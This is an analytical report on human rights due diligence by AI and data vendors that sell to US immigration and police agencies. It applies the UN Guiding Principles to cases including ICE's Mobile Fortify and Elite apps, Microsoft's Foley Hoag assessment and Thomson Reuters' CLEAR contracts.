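# Human rights due diligence by AI vendors that supply police, immigration and border agencies

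## What a vendor owes people affected by its government customers

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds out whom its business may harm, acts to prevent or reduce that harm, and accounts for what it did. The standard for it is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They apply to every company, including vendors that sell AI, data and cloud services to enforcement agencies, meaning public bodies that can stop, search, arrest, detain or deport people. A vendor's product usually causes harm indirectly, when an officer acts on the information it displays, and most of the disagreement about what vendors owe stems from this indirect role.

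A federal court case in Oregon shows how a vendor's product can affect a person. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the events, based on the judge's later opinion. On 30 October 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, went to an apartment complex in the town of Woodburn, acting on "intelligence" from their Portland field office. One officer called the site "target rich" in a group chat because the owners of several vehicles there had some criminal or immigration history. The team sent number plates to a colleague, who ran them through a database. A man got into a white van that the plate check linked to someone on a target list, and the officers followed it without confirming who was driving. During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman,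 identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, and ran the picture through a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify. It returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else. ICE moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day and released her within days, after her lawyers had gone to court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

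Officers also testified that they used a newer app, Elite, in their Oregon operations, and one of them compared it to Google Maps. It plots people with an "immigration nexus", a phrase broad enough to cover someone who immigrated lawfully and later became a citizen. In January 2026, 404 Media's *ELITE* had already traced the app to Palantir, a US data-analytics company, and 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE, the Tool Palantir Made* described its main functions: a map of potential deportation targets, a dossier on each, and a "confidence score" for the person's address, based partly on health department data. One witness in Oregon said the leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". It is unclear whether Elite picked out that apartment complex, since the testimony mentions only the field office's "intelligence".

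On 4 February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop arresting people in Oregon without warrants unless they were likely to escape (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there’s a risk*). The government appealed in April. The order binds ICE, and neither Palantir nor NEC was a defendant. NEC is the Japanese company whose technology does the face matching in ICE's Mobile Fortify app, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

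Agencies buy more than maps and face matching. ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), publishes an inventory of its AI, and FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted more than 200 active uses in January 2026, up nearly 37 percent in about six months. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) highlighted software that sorts the contents of seized phones, analyses social media and flags anomalies in passports. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* described tools that triage and translate tips from the public, and others, such as ICE's "Hurricane Score", that estimate who will miss check-ins while living outside detention. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* pages also list face searches from Clearview AI, spyware from Paragon and a $30 million Palantir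 platform called ImmigrationOS. City police buy similar tools. Microsoft developed and maintains the New York police's Domain Awareness System, which joins cameras, number-plate readers and radiation sensors, according to *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* by Open MIC, a non-profit that works with shareholders of technology companies.

Some of these products are designed to find people, while others, such as cloud storage and language models, are general tools that police also use. A single product can combine the two. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, Palantir supplies Elite, which uses commercially available language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. A model's developer can therefore be linked to an arrest through two contracts, its own with the vendor and the vendor's with the agency.

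### The UN Guiding Principles and the steps of due diligence

The Guiding Principles have three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and address harms they are involved in. People who suffer harm should have access to a remedy through a court, another state body or a complaints procedure run by the company.

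The United Nations text deliberately distinguishes a state's "duty", which is an obligation under international law, from a company's "responsibility", which is a standard of expected conduct. The text expressly creates no new legal obligations, so a vendor's legal exposure depends mainly on national statutes and courts. The vendor's responsibility goes beyond compliance with national law and applies whether or not a government meets its own obligations. If a vendor answers a complaint by saying that its customer's use was lawful, the reply is relevant but incomplete. The vendor also cannot offset the harm by doing good elsewhere. Its responsibility covers, at a minimum, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main UN covenants and the core labour conventions. Where particular groups are at risk, it also covers rights in further instruments, such as the Convention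 on the Rights of the Child.

To meet the responsibility, a company needs a public policy commitment, a due diligence process and a way to remedy harm. Under Principle 17, the process has four steps: assess the impacts, act on the findings, track the response, and communicate what the company has done. It covers risks to people, which may differ sharply from risks to the company. A contract can be profitable and legally safe for the vendor and still lead to serious harm for the people whose addresses are mapped under it. Due diligence should begin early, because contract terms can already raise or lower the risk.

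A human rights impact assessment is part of the first step. The company identifies who may be affected in the specific setting where the customer will use the product, which of their rights are at stake, and how the product could harm them. It should consult these people directly or, where it cannot, turn to credible independent experts such as human rights defenders. Direct consultation is difficult for a vendor to an immigration service, because people who fear deportation have good reason to avoid meeting the agency's supplier.

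Vendors need to assess human rights risks more than once. Principle 18 calls for an assessment before a new relationship, before major decisions such as a product launch, when the operating environment changes, and periodically in between. An ICE agent testified in Oregon that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A target like that changes the risk of a lead-finding tool even if its code stays the same, and an assessment made before the target existed would in effect cover a different product.

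The remaining steps determine whether an assessment has any effect. To act on the findings, a company has to give responsibility to people with enough authority and budget to respond. At a vendor, these are people who can change a product or turn down a sale. Tracking requires indicators and outside feedback, including from the people affected. For a face-matching app, the obvious indicators are how often a match was wrong and what then happened to the person, and the vendor will normally depend on the agency for both. A company whose products carry a risk of severe harm should also report formally, with enough detail for outsiders to judge its response. It may withhold some information to protect legitimate commercial confidentiality or the safety of the people concerned, but it still has to give an account.

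### Cause, contribute, directly linked

What a vendor must do about a harm depends on how the vendor is involved in it. The United Nations text distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it. The policing examples that follow are hypothetical.

A company causes a harm when its own activities bring it about. Suppose a vendor collects photographs of millions of people without their consent and builds a face search for the police. The vendor has already invaded their privacy before any officer runs a search. It has to stop, and either provide a remedy or help provide one.

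When a vendor contributes to a harm, at least one other party is also involved. For example, a vendor might set its software to return a candidate however weak the resemblance, and train officers to treat the result as an identification. If the police then arrest the wrong man, the vendor's choices made that mistake more likely. The vendor must end its own part in the harm by raising the threshold and correcting the training, use its leverage over the police to reduce whatever harm remains, and take part in the remedy.

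A company is directly linked to a harm when it has not contributed to the harm, but a business relationship connects the harm to its products or services. For example, a police force might keep its case files on an ordinary commercial cloud and use them to plan unlawful raids, with no special help from the cloud company. The company should still try to prevent or reduce the harm, mainly by using its leverage over the police force. It does not have to provide a remedy, though it may choose to help provide one.

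A vendor's responsibility therefore depends largely on whether it has contributed to a harm or is merely linked to it, and the Guiding Principles supply no ready test. The UN human rights office has tried to provide one through its B-Tech project, which began in 2019 and applies the principles to technology companies. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) starts from the premise that a company must examine and adapt its own practices as well as influence its partners. A companion paper, OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), covers how to find those risks. According to B-Tech, as quoted by Open MIC, a company contributes when its decisions "facilitated or incentivized the user" in a way that made the harm more likely. Those decisions include design, promotion, licensing and oversight of use.

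B-Tech gives three factors for recognising contribution, and does not treat them as exhaustive:

- how far the company's actions or decisions enabled the conditions in which the product could cause harm;
- how far its design, promotion and marketing encouraged customers to use the product in harmful ways;
- whether it knew, or should have known, of a human rights risk in a technology, customer or user and failed to act on it.

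The first factor is contentious because nearly any input enables what people do with it. A seller of general-purpose computing can compare itself to a paper mill whose paper is used to print a libel. Foley Hoag, the law firm that assessed Microsoft's sales to US agencies, reasoned in roughly this way when it concluded that the company's cloud services could "at most" be directly linked to harm. Open MIC rejects the comparison, arguing that a technology vendor's business model and continuing role set it apart from a supplier of raw materials. I think the third factor may offer a better reply, because a vendor with a running contract with a named agency can often find out how its technology will be used, whereas a paper mill rarely knows what will be printed on its paper.

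Because of that third factor, a vendor's position can change even if its product does not. A company that was only linked to an abuse may start contributing to it if it learns of the abuse and carries on as before. *Surveillance Businesses Have Human Rights Responsibilities* (Stanley, 2025) recounts that Amnesty International wrote to Palantir and Babel Street, another data-analytics company, in 2025, invoking the Guiding Principles and calling on both to stop their immigration enforcement work immediately. Such a letter does not prove an abuse, but it makes it hard for a company to claim later that it did not know, and a published court opinion makes that even harder.

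DHS's test for Elite is narrower than B-Tech's. DHS decided that the tool was not "high-impact", the US government's label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It reasoned that the AI only extracts and tidies addresses, and that officers review the leads before acting. Both points may be true, but B-Tech's test is whether the company's decisions made the harm more likely. Human review does not settle that, especially where officers act on a lead by stopping a van without confirming who is in it. The public evidence supports a fair case for contribution under the first factor and a growing one under the third. How Palantir designed and promoted the tool for its customer is much less clear, so contribution is arguable but not established.

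### Severity and leverage

Few vendors can deal with every risk at once. Under Principle 24, they should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. The United Nations commentary treats severity as relative to the other harms a company has identified, and a small company with a dangerous product is not exempt because of its size.

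The harm from enforcement technology tends to be grave, widespread and hard to undo. Detention takes away a person's liberty. According to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*, a senior ICE official said that Palantir's systems put some 20 million people within reach of an officer's phone. M-J-M-A-'s lawyers filed a petition on the day of her arrest, but someone deported before finding a lawyer is in a far worse position to undo the harm. FedScoop reported that when DHS published its inventory in January 2026, ICE had been using Mobile Fortify for about eight months and still had no appeal process for people who wanted to contest its results.

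Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of the party that does the harm. A vendor may have leverage through contract terms, technical limits, training or control over updates, but it may have very little if the agency can switch suppliers in a month. Where leverage is weak, the company should try to increase it, such as by offering help and incentives or acting with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that leaving might do.

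That last condition gives vendors their best argument for staying. A supplier that leaves can no longer fix errors, and a less careful one may take its place. But a vendor that makes this argument needs evidence that it influences the customer. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show its efforts to reduce the abuse, and should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences of the connection. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the vendor needs to see change. Amnesty in effect judged that the time for persuasion had run out when it demanded that Palantir and Babel Street stop immediately.

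### When the customer is a state

The Guiding Principles count state bodies among a company's business relationships, so sales to the police are not exempt. But the framework fits these sales awkwardly because it usually relies on the state to regulate the company and compensate its victims. When an enforcement agency does the harm, people need protection from that same state.

States have obligations as buyers. They should oversee companies that provide services affecting human rights, and should use their purchasing to promote respect for those rights. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applied these obligations to AI and found significant gaps in the laws that govern how states buy and use it. The law often places the fewest limits on the customers with the most power over people. The Working Group pointed to the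 national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI convention and to broad exceptions in the EU's AI Act for some high-risk sectors.

Vendors sometimes reply that elected governments and courts, rather than software companies, should decide how the police do their work. They are partly right, since nobody chose Palantir or Microsoft to set immigration policy, and in Oregon a court did step in. But Kasubhai's order came more than three months after the Woodburn arrests, and due diligence is meant to work beforehand. A vendor that declines a sale, or sells with limits, is also deciding only what it will supply, which leaves the government's legal powers unchanged.

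Secrecy makes each step of due diligence harder. ICE and DHS generally don't answer journalists' questions about how they use Palantir's technology, and much of the public knowledge of Elite comes from leaked material and sworn testimony. Official disclosure helps, but the agency decides how much to disclose. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that ICE had moved a number-plate tool back to pilot status and removed every entry about its safeguards. ICE had also used a translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the inventory showed it as deployed. A vendor may know more than the public through support requests or usage records, or it may have agreed to a contract that denies it this information. In the second case, it has given up its ability to assess and track, which is a reason to review those terms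 before signing.

A government that buys a company's software can also regulate the company, and reward or punish it in dealings unrelated to the contract. In 2019 the United States sanctioned two Chinese camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua, over their role in surveillance tied to the repression of Uighurs. Stanley, who writes for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the same reasoning should now trouble companies that serve US immigration enforcement. The point about consistency is fair, but the US government is unlikely to sanction a vendor for helping its own agencies.

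Under Principle 23, when a government's demands conflict with human rights, a company should honour those rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate its efforts. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue wherever it operates, giving that risk the same standing within the company as bribery or fraud.

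## Human rights impact assessments commissioned by vendors

A vendor may have its own staff assess its products, or it may hire an outside firm. The vendor chooses and pays that firm and usually sets the scope, so the value of the assessment depends heavily on the terms of the engagement. Microsoft and Thomson Reuters, a Toronto company that sells legal research, news and investigative databases, both commissioned outside assessments after shareholders questioned their sales to US enforcement agencies. Microsoft published a report of about 50 pages, while Thomson Reuters published a one-page summary.

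### How shareholders obtained the Microsoft assessment

In June 2021 the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, filed a shareholder resolution asking Microsoft for an independent assessment of its products and government contracts. Investor Advocates for Social Justice supported the filing, and Open MIC helped to develop the resolution. The investors were concerned about Microsoft's work for ICE, the surveillance system it had built with the New York police, and its contracts with the Department of Defense. Investors can use such a resolution to bargain, because they can withdraw it before the vote at the company's annual meeting if the company offers them enough.

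Microsoft agreed in October 2021 to commission an independent human rights impact assessment, and the investors withdrew the resolution. By then the company had paused sales of face recognition to police departments but still sold them other software, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021). Foley Hoag would carry out the assessment. Under the terms described in Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment*, the firm would design the report's structure with Microsoft but keep "editorial control" over its contents. It would also consult the communities most affected, which Open MIC's director, Michael Connor, called "a very big request on our part" in Open MIC's *Microsoft Agrees to Human Rights Review in Deals With Law Enforcement, Government*.

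Microsoft ruled out a review of all its specific contracts in its public announcement, and it also excluded military work from the final scope. When Foley Hoag discussed the military exclusion with about twenty civil society representatives who had worked on the resolution, many were disappointed. The representatives had little bargaining power left because the investors had already given up their vote.

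### What Foley Hoag examined and what it left out

Foley Hoag worked on *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* from March 2022 to April 2023. The assessment came out in June 2023, about six months late. The firm's business and human rights practice had previously assisted John Ruggie, the chief drafter of the UN Guiding Principles.

The assessors first read Microsoft's policies, internal documents and outside reporting. They then interviewed more than 50 people, including 11 senior executives from Microsoft's legal and external affairs department and representatives of 35 outside organisations, and spent three days at the company's headquarters. Three of the outside interviewees had government experience, one as a Justice Department lawyer, one as a county prosecutor and one as a member of a federal board. The assessors identified discriminatory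 surveillance, invasion of privacy, and discriminatory arrest and imprisonment as the most serious harms to Black, Indigenous and other people of colour. They then asked whether Microsoft caused, contributed to or was directly linked to these harms.

Microsoft left out the military to keep the assessment from becoming too broad. Its executives told the assessors that defence work involves different regulations and specialised products, and that covering it would crowd out the question about race. Some of the groups replied that military and civilian uses overlap. Both points have some merit, and a study of police and immigration agencies alone is still coherent.

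Excluding contracts did more damage, because a vendor's involvement depends on what it agreed to build, maintain and monitor, and the contract records most of that. Without contracts, Foley Hoag could describe what Microsoft's cloud can do, but not what ICE had bought or what help came with it. The assessors cited a procurement forecast for ICE's purchases and a news article for Microsoft's bid to support RAVEn, an ICE system for finding enforcement targets in large datasets.

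Foley Hoag gave two reasons for excluding the contracts: they held information that Microsoft or the customer regarded as confidential, and there were too many of them, with different terms, to assess properly. The number of contracts was a reason not to read them all, but the firm could still have read two or three, starting with those for ICE and New York. Law firms routinely read confidential documents, and Foley Hoag could have published its conclusions without publishing the text of the contracts.

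### Microsoft's involvement, product by product

Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, on which customers store data and run their own software. Microsoft told the assessors that such services are "inert", much like bridge-building materials supplied to a city. Most of the civil society groups replied that some abuses would be less effective without Microsoft's technology, so the company was at least directly linked to those abuses.

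Foley Hoag saw good arguments on both sides. Azure gives agencies abilities, including surveillance, that they lack the skill and money to develop, but the customer decides what to build on it. The firm concluded that an ordinary licence could at most make Microsoft directly linked to harm, but declined to say whether it did. It said Microsoft should reduce the harm anyway, as good practice, and added that a less careful supplier would probably replace Microsoft if it left the market.

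Foley Hoag was even more reluctant to classify apps that other developers build on Azure. One was Coptivity, a voice assistant that the San Diego County sheriff's department created at a Microsoft programming event in 2018. Officers could use it to look up a car's registration and the owner's criminal and mental health background. Another was IDentify, a Veritone tool for picking out suspects, which Microsoft's online marketplace listed as a "preferred solution". Microsoft's website said its experts had chosen such products, but its executives told the assessors that the label meant only that the products were technically compatible. Foley Hoag saw no need to assign a formal level of responsibility for any of these apps.

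New York's Domain Awareness System was different because Microsoft developed it with the New York police, in 2012, initially for counterterrorism. The system draws on camera and number-plate data, emergency calls, arrest and warrant records, and gunshot sensors. Microsoft called it "tailor made" and planned to sell versions to other forces, with 30 percent of the revenue going to the New York police. Foley Hoag found that Microsoft was directly linked to any abuses the system enabled. It did not find that Microsoft had contributed to them, which would have made the company responsible for helping to provide a remedy, but it called the question "a close one".

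### Testing Open MIC's objection

Open MIC's main criticisms were that Foley Hoag had cited nothing from the UN's B-Tech project and had compared sophisticated cloud services to bridge parts and paper.

The first criticism is accurate but matters less than it seems, because Foley Hoag quoted Ruggie's own test. The test's factors are how far a company enabled, encouraged or motivated a harm, whether it knew or should have known about the harm, and how well it tried to reduce it. They are close to those on B-Tech's list. The assessors had a usable test, and the problem is how they applied it to New York.

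The assessors reasoned that building a police system does not encourage or motivate abuse. They accepted that the system might enable abuse, but counted this only towards direct linkage and never considered what Microsoft knew. Yet their discussion of Azure said that Microsoft's products "make easier surveillance and privacy abuses", and that the company was aware of systematic and severe abuses in policing. If that holds for a general platform, it holds more strongly for a system that Microsoft customised for one police force. Microsoft's efforts to reduce harm, including its ban on the use of Azure face recognition by US police departments, count in its favour. Even so, the assessors' own findings would have supported a conclusion of contribution at least as well as one of direct linkage.

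The assessors also relied on two examples from the UN's interpretive guide. In the first, a company that builds and maintains a detention camp where inmates suffer inhumane treatment may be contributing to the harm. In the second, a bank whose borrower evicts communities, in breach of standards the two had agreed, may only be directly linked to the harm. Foley Hoag thought the New York system was closer to the loan, but neither example settles which category Microsoft falls into. The bank had set standards, whereas the assessors found nothing in Microsoft's terms that made use of a product conditional on respect for human rights, apart from a general ban on violating "the rights of others". Microsoft also built and maintained a system, much as the company in the first example did with the camp. But a camp where guards abuse inmates is a far narrower and more obviously dangerous project than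 a system that also circulates missing-person alerts.

Open MIC's criticism of the comparison to building materials is stronger. Foley Hoag took the comparison from Microsoft and presented it as its own analysis, in almost the same words. The comparison also leaves out that a cloud company runs the service every day and can switch it off. Microsoft's terms already allowed it to suspend a customer immediately for breaking the face recognition ban. The company's 2018 assessment of AI had identified a continuing relationship as a source of leverage, along with customisation and how easily the customer could go elsewhere.

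Microsoft can fairly answer that it sees little of what its customers do because it has a duty to keep their data private. Still, when it investigated an Israeli military customer in 2025, it found evidence of the reported use in its own business records, without opening the customer's files.

The B-Tech passages that Open MIC quotes establish that a technology company can contribute to abuse through the way customers use its products, but not that every sale of cloud storage to a police force does so. Open MIC itself called a different result only "arguable", and it was an interested party, having helped with the resolution and given the assessors an interview. The most defensible reading is probably that a plain Azure licence to an agency with a record of abuse links Microsoft directly to that abuse, while the New York system counts as contribution if the contracts confirm Microsoft's public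 description of its role.

### The 23 recommendations and what followed

In 21 of its 23 recommendations, Foley Hoag asks Microsoft to "consider" something. None of the 23 is to refuse or end a contract. In the recommendation on credible reports of abuse, Foley Hoag assumes Microsoft will stay involved and proposes training and consultation. Several recommendations address a weakness within Microsoft, which had few written procedures for spotting human rights risks and relied on lawyers in each business group to raise them.

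Open MIC supported the recommendations and asked Microsoft to publish a timetable and report its progress. The best available account of later changes is Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which the company wrote after the Israeli case. Some of the reforms in it overlap with Foley Hoag's proposals, but the document does not mention the 2023 assessment, so the overlap does not prove that the assessment led to the reforms.

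| Foley Hoag's recommendations, by number | Closest later step in Microsoft's summary |
|---|---|
| 1–2. Strengthen the human rights statement; add police case studies and outside feedback to the AI standard | None |
| 3. Add human rights options to the form employees use to report concerns | A new "Trusted Technology Review" section in the reporting portal, open to anonymous reports |
| 4. Consider remedies for harm where Microsoft's consultants helped build the product | None |
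| 5–6. Strengthen the human rights team and let it run outside engagement | The team is revising the triggers for extra due diligence and the routes for escalating concerns |
| 7. Oversee outside developers and partners that serve agencies | None |
| 8. Find ways to block harmful uses of the riskiest AI | A code of conduct bans some uses and requires human oversight; a 2025 assessment covered generative AI |
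| 9. Keep a database of due diligence on high-risk products | None, though Microsoft says it tracks how it carries out findings |
| 10, 13. Refer to human rights in contracts and press customers to respect them | Terms bar uses that violate human rights, including mass surveillance of civilians |
| 11–12. Offer agencies human rights training | Guidance and training for employees only |
| 14. Respond to credible reports of abuse | Services disabled for an Israeli military customer; no US case |
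| 15. Recheck due diligence on the riskiest uses | Periodic reviews when a project or its setting changes, and a stronger review before national security contracts |
| 16–20. Plan engagement with outside groups, open a channel for their concerns, work on law reform and research | A general account of regular consultation; no dedicated channel |
| 21. Discuss the findings with the groups interviewed | None |
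| 22. Commission further assessments, including one on military customers | An investigation of the Israeli case; no assessment of US military sales |
| 23. Use the findings in the internal civil rights review | None |

Microsoft may have done more than it has described there, but the steps that match the recommendations are mostly internal procedures. The gaps are largest where a recommendation would have reached people outside the company, through remedies, agency training or talks with the groups interviewed. Foley Hoag also wrote that Microsoft's list of priority issues would have to include racial discrimination by high-risk agencies. Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report* for the 2025 fiscal year lists the priority issues as accessibility, digital safety and privacy, responsible AI, labour rights, and responsible sourcing. Police use could come under privacy or AI, but it is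 not listed separately.

### Thomson Reuters and CLEAR

CLEAR is an investigative database that combines billions of records from public and private sources into profiles of individuals. Thomson Reuters sells it to ICE, along with access to more than 20 billion number-plate scans. *The Risk Multiplier* (2026), a memo to investors from the B.C. General Employees' Union (BCGEU), put the active contracts with ICE and its parent department at up to $60 million in April 2026. The union is a small shareholder in Thomson Reuters and has campaigned over these sales since 2019.

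Its first resolutions, in 2020 and 2021, asked Thomson Reuters to adopt the UN Guiding Principles. The company did so in 2022 and promised to conduct regular human rights impact assessments and publish the key findings (LawNext, 2026). The consultancy Article One helped it assess its whole business in 2022 and again in 2025, and the company plans to repeat the assessment every three years.

Thomson Reuters has disclosed very little of its 2022 and 2025 assessments. According to BCGEU, the 2022 findings it shared amounted to a few bullet points, and the company said it could share no more. One of the five risks concerned people whose data the company holds, but none of the points discussed police use. The 2025 results appear in the company's *Human Rights Statement* (2023), updated in May 2026. The company wrote that the findings were "largely similar" to those of 2022, except that AI was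 now an issue for all the groups at risk and some risk ratings had fallen. It did not say which ratings fell or why. It then lists priorities, including stronger privacy protection, less bias in algorithms, and AI tools that "uphold the presumption of innocence". The document does not contain the terms "ICE", "CLEAR" or "law enforcement".

The union then asked for an assessment of one part of the business. In a resolution filed for 2026, which is reproduced in the database of the investor network PRI, it requested an independent, public study of how the products may contribute to harm when enforcement agencies use them, including in combination with other surveillance technology. The request to cover such combinations was new. According to the union, CLEAR was preferred to its competitors in a 2023 contract review because it was integrated with number-plate data and with PenLink, a company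 that supplies phone location data. The union also wrote that Palantir's Elite app draws on Thomson Reuters data.

### The company's defence

The board urged shareholders to reject the proposal. According to LawNext's summary of its statement, the board called another assessment "duplicative" because the 2025 one had covered the company's "investigative solutions" and produced a three-year plan. It argued that CLEAR is not a surveillance tool and that its records are public or available from other data sellers. The company checks customers' credentials, audits their use and can close their accounts. It also promised to investigate uses that are legal in the customer's country but may conflict with international human rights norms. The board also cited CLEAR's benefits in child exploitation and human trafficking cases.

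The promise about international norms goes further than the usual reply that the customer's use was lawful, and many critics ask for audits. But BCGEU noted that Thomson Reuters does not disclose how many audits it conducts, what they examine or how many have led it to end a contract. The claim that the data is available elsewhere is weaker, because court records, addresses and plate sightings reveal far more together than separately, and customers pay for the combination.

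Thomson Reuters told LawNext that "Palantir is not a customer of CLEAR" and that its standard terms forbid passing the data to third parties. Both statements could be true and still not answer the union, because ICE is a customer of both companies and could connect their products itself. The union cited ICE contract documents that required CLEAR to work with an earlier Palantir system. The board's statement did not address that point.

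Outsiders cannot tell whether a second assessment would duplicate the first. Article One may have studied ICE's use of CLEAR closely, but the published summary, which covers topics from equal pay to the safety of journalists in war zones, contains no sign that it did. A company-wide study is a sensible way to identify the most serious risks, but it would normally lead to a closer look at the products that carry them.

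Some of the company's employees were also concerned, and in early 2026 a group of them wrote to the leadership asking it not to renew the ICE contracts. According to BCGEU, the company reportedly shut down internal discussion of the subject, and later renewed and expanded its contracts. One of the organisers, Billie Little, says the company investigated and then dismissed her over her role, and she has sued it as a whistleblower. No court has yet tested her account. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, it could reveal more about the contracts than either assessment has.

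### The vote of June 2026

In the shareholder vote on 10 June, the proposal received 14,872,838 votes, or 3.68 percent, with 386,045,665 against and 3,717,028 abstentions (Thomson Reuters, 2026). This percentage is a poor measure of support among ordinary investors because Woodbridge, the Thomson family's company, controls roughly 68 percent of the shares.

Support among the other shareholders was probably about 14 percent. Thomson Reuters' *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) gives a market value of $38.7 billion and a price of $87.43 a share in April, which implies about 443 million shares, of which Woodbridge would hold about 301 million. Woodbridge probably voted all of them against the proposal, since five of the 14 board nominees were affiliated with it and the board opposed the measure. If so, the other shareholders accounted for 103.6 million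 of the 404.6 million votes and abstentions, including the 14.9 million votes in favour.

The result changes little with the details of the calculation. Leaving out abstentions raises it to 15 percent, and a Woodbridge stake of 70 percent would raise it to nearly 16. It covers only shareholders who voted. Support was between 10 and 11 percent of all the stock outside Woodbridge.

This was still a poor result for the union, BCGEU. Its 2025 resolution on extending the Guiding Principles to the company's AI products had won about 20 percent of independent votes, according to LawNext. Glass Lewis, one of the two main firms that advise large investors how to vote, backed the union that year. In 2026 both Glass Lewis and the other firm, ISS, recommended voting against, according to AllMind's *Thomson Reuters faces shareholder vote over ICE contracts*, an automated news summary.

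Investors had different reasons. Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it saw no "significant gaps" in how the company managed or reported the risk, according to CP24's *Shareholder challenge to Thomson Reuters over ICE contracts wins only slim support*. Douglas Chia, a governance consultant quoted there, thought the largest holders either found the measure unnecessary or did not want a confrontation with the Trump administration. The fund's judgement is hard to reconcile with a one-page summary that never mentions police customers, unless the fund gave weight to the board's description of unpublished work.

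Together, the vote and the Microsoft case suggest that resolutions get results mainly through negotiation. Microsoft's investors never held a vote, and Thomson Reuters adopted the Guiding Principles after two years of pressure from a shareholder that could not have outvoted Woodbridge. Negotiation, however, lets a company grant the request in general terms and keep control of the details. Microsoft left out contracts and military work, and Thomson Reuters agreed to publish "key findings" but decided for itself how much to disclose.

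### How the two assessments compare

The scope of Microsoft's assessment was more useful for anyone worried about policing, because it covered one kind of customer in one country. The Thomson Reuters studies covered employees, suppliers, customers, communities and people in its databases across the world. A study that broad can rank risks, but it has less room to trace each one from a search to an arrest.

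Microsoft and Thomson Reuters both paid their assessors, which is normal and does not necessarily determine the findings. Foley Hoag, which assessed Microsoft, named its team, stated that it had independence over research and content, and set out critics' views at length. But it also praised Microsoft as a "human rights leader" and used the company's own analogy, which gives some reason for caution. Outside readers can hardly judge Article One's independence in its work for Thomson Reuters, because the public sees only what management wrote about that work.

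Neither case offers evidence that an assessor read an ICE contract. Foley Hoag stated that it had read no specific contracts with US government agencies. It is unclear from the Thomson Reuters statement whether its assessor read any ICE contracts.

Microsoft only partly kept its promise to shareholders on consultation. Foley Hoag's annex names 19 organisations that agreed to be listed, including Human Rights Watch, Color of Change, several investment firms and a county prosecutor's office. The report describes no interviews with people whom police or ICE had stopped, arrested or detained. Consulting experts and advocates instead may have been the only practical option, but the assessors did not explain the choice. Thomson Reuters makes a general commitment to engage with affected people or their representatives, but does not name anyone it consulted in 2025.

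The most important of these differences is whether the vendor published the full assessment. Open MIC was able to find faults in the Microsoft assessment because Microsoft released the whole text, and a later assessor can correct the reasoning about New York without starting again. BCGEU had no such text to examine, so it argued largely from procurement records and press reports.

### The $125 million contract

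Three months after the vote, ICE chose Thomson Reuters Special Services, a subsidiary, for a $125 million contract to monitor a million people. Wilkinson (2026) reported on 24 September, in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, that ICE's stated aim is to find "potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize". The work was to begin within days. The defence contractor CACI ran the previous service from 2020 to March 2025, for about $106 million. ICE had asked potential suppliers about data including social media posts, court records, international travel and location.

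ICE's award of the contract bears on the argument that a less careful supplier will always step in. More than 50 companies answered ICE's first inquiry. ICE then changed its requirements, announced in July that it would buy from Thomson Reuters without competition, and withdrew that plan in August after industry feedback. It had received one offer when it made the award in September. Other companies clearly wanted this kind of work, so Thomson Reuters could in principle have been replaced. But a vendor that is the only bidder, on requirements its rivals did not meet, has more leverage than most vendors, at least until it signs.

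The contract also raises questions that the published findings do not cover. The company's priorities include AI and data tools that respect the presumption of innocence, and a service meant to flag people before any crime has taken place is clearly in tension with that principle. Advocates told Wilkinson that research gives little support to predicting who will become a criminal. An assessment of this contract would have to examine how ICE picks the million people, how often an alert is wrong, what officers do when they receive one, and how a person could find out and object. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, the Department of Homeland Security declined to discuss "law enforcement sensitive methods". The 2025 assessment was complete before ICE announced the purchase, and the next company-wide one is due in 2028.

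## Child rights impact assessments and enforcement technology

A child rights impact assessment examines how a product, policy or activity affects the rights of people under 18, as set out in the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The steps are similar to those in the assessments that Microsoft and Thomson Reuters commissioned, but the list of rights is longer and the people affected can rarely speak up for themselves. Nearly every state is a party to the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, which limits its use in a court case against ICE. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a vendor to ICE should still take the Convention into account.

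### What a general assessment can miss

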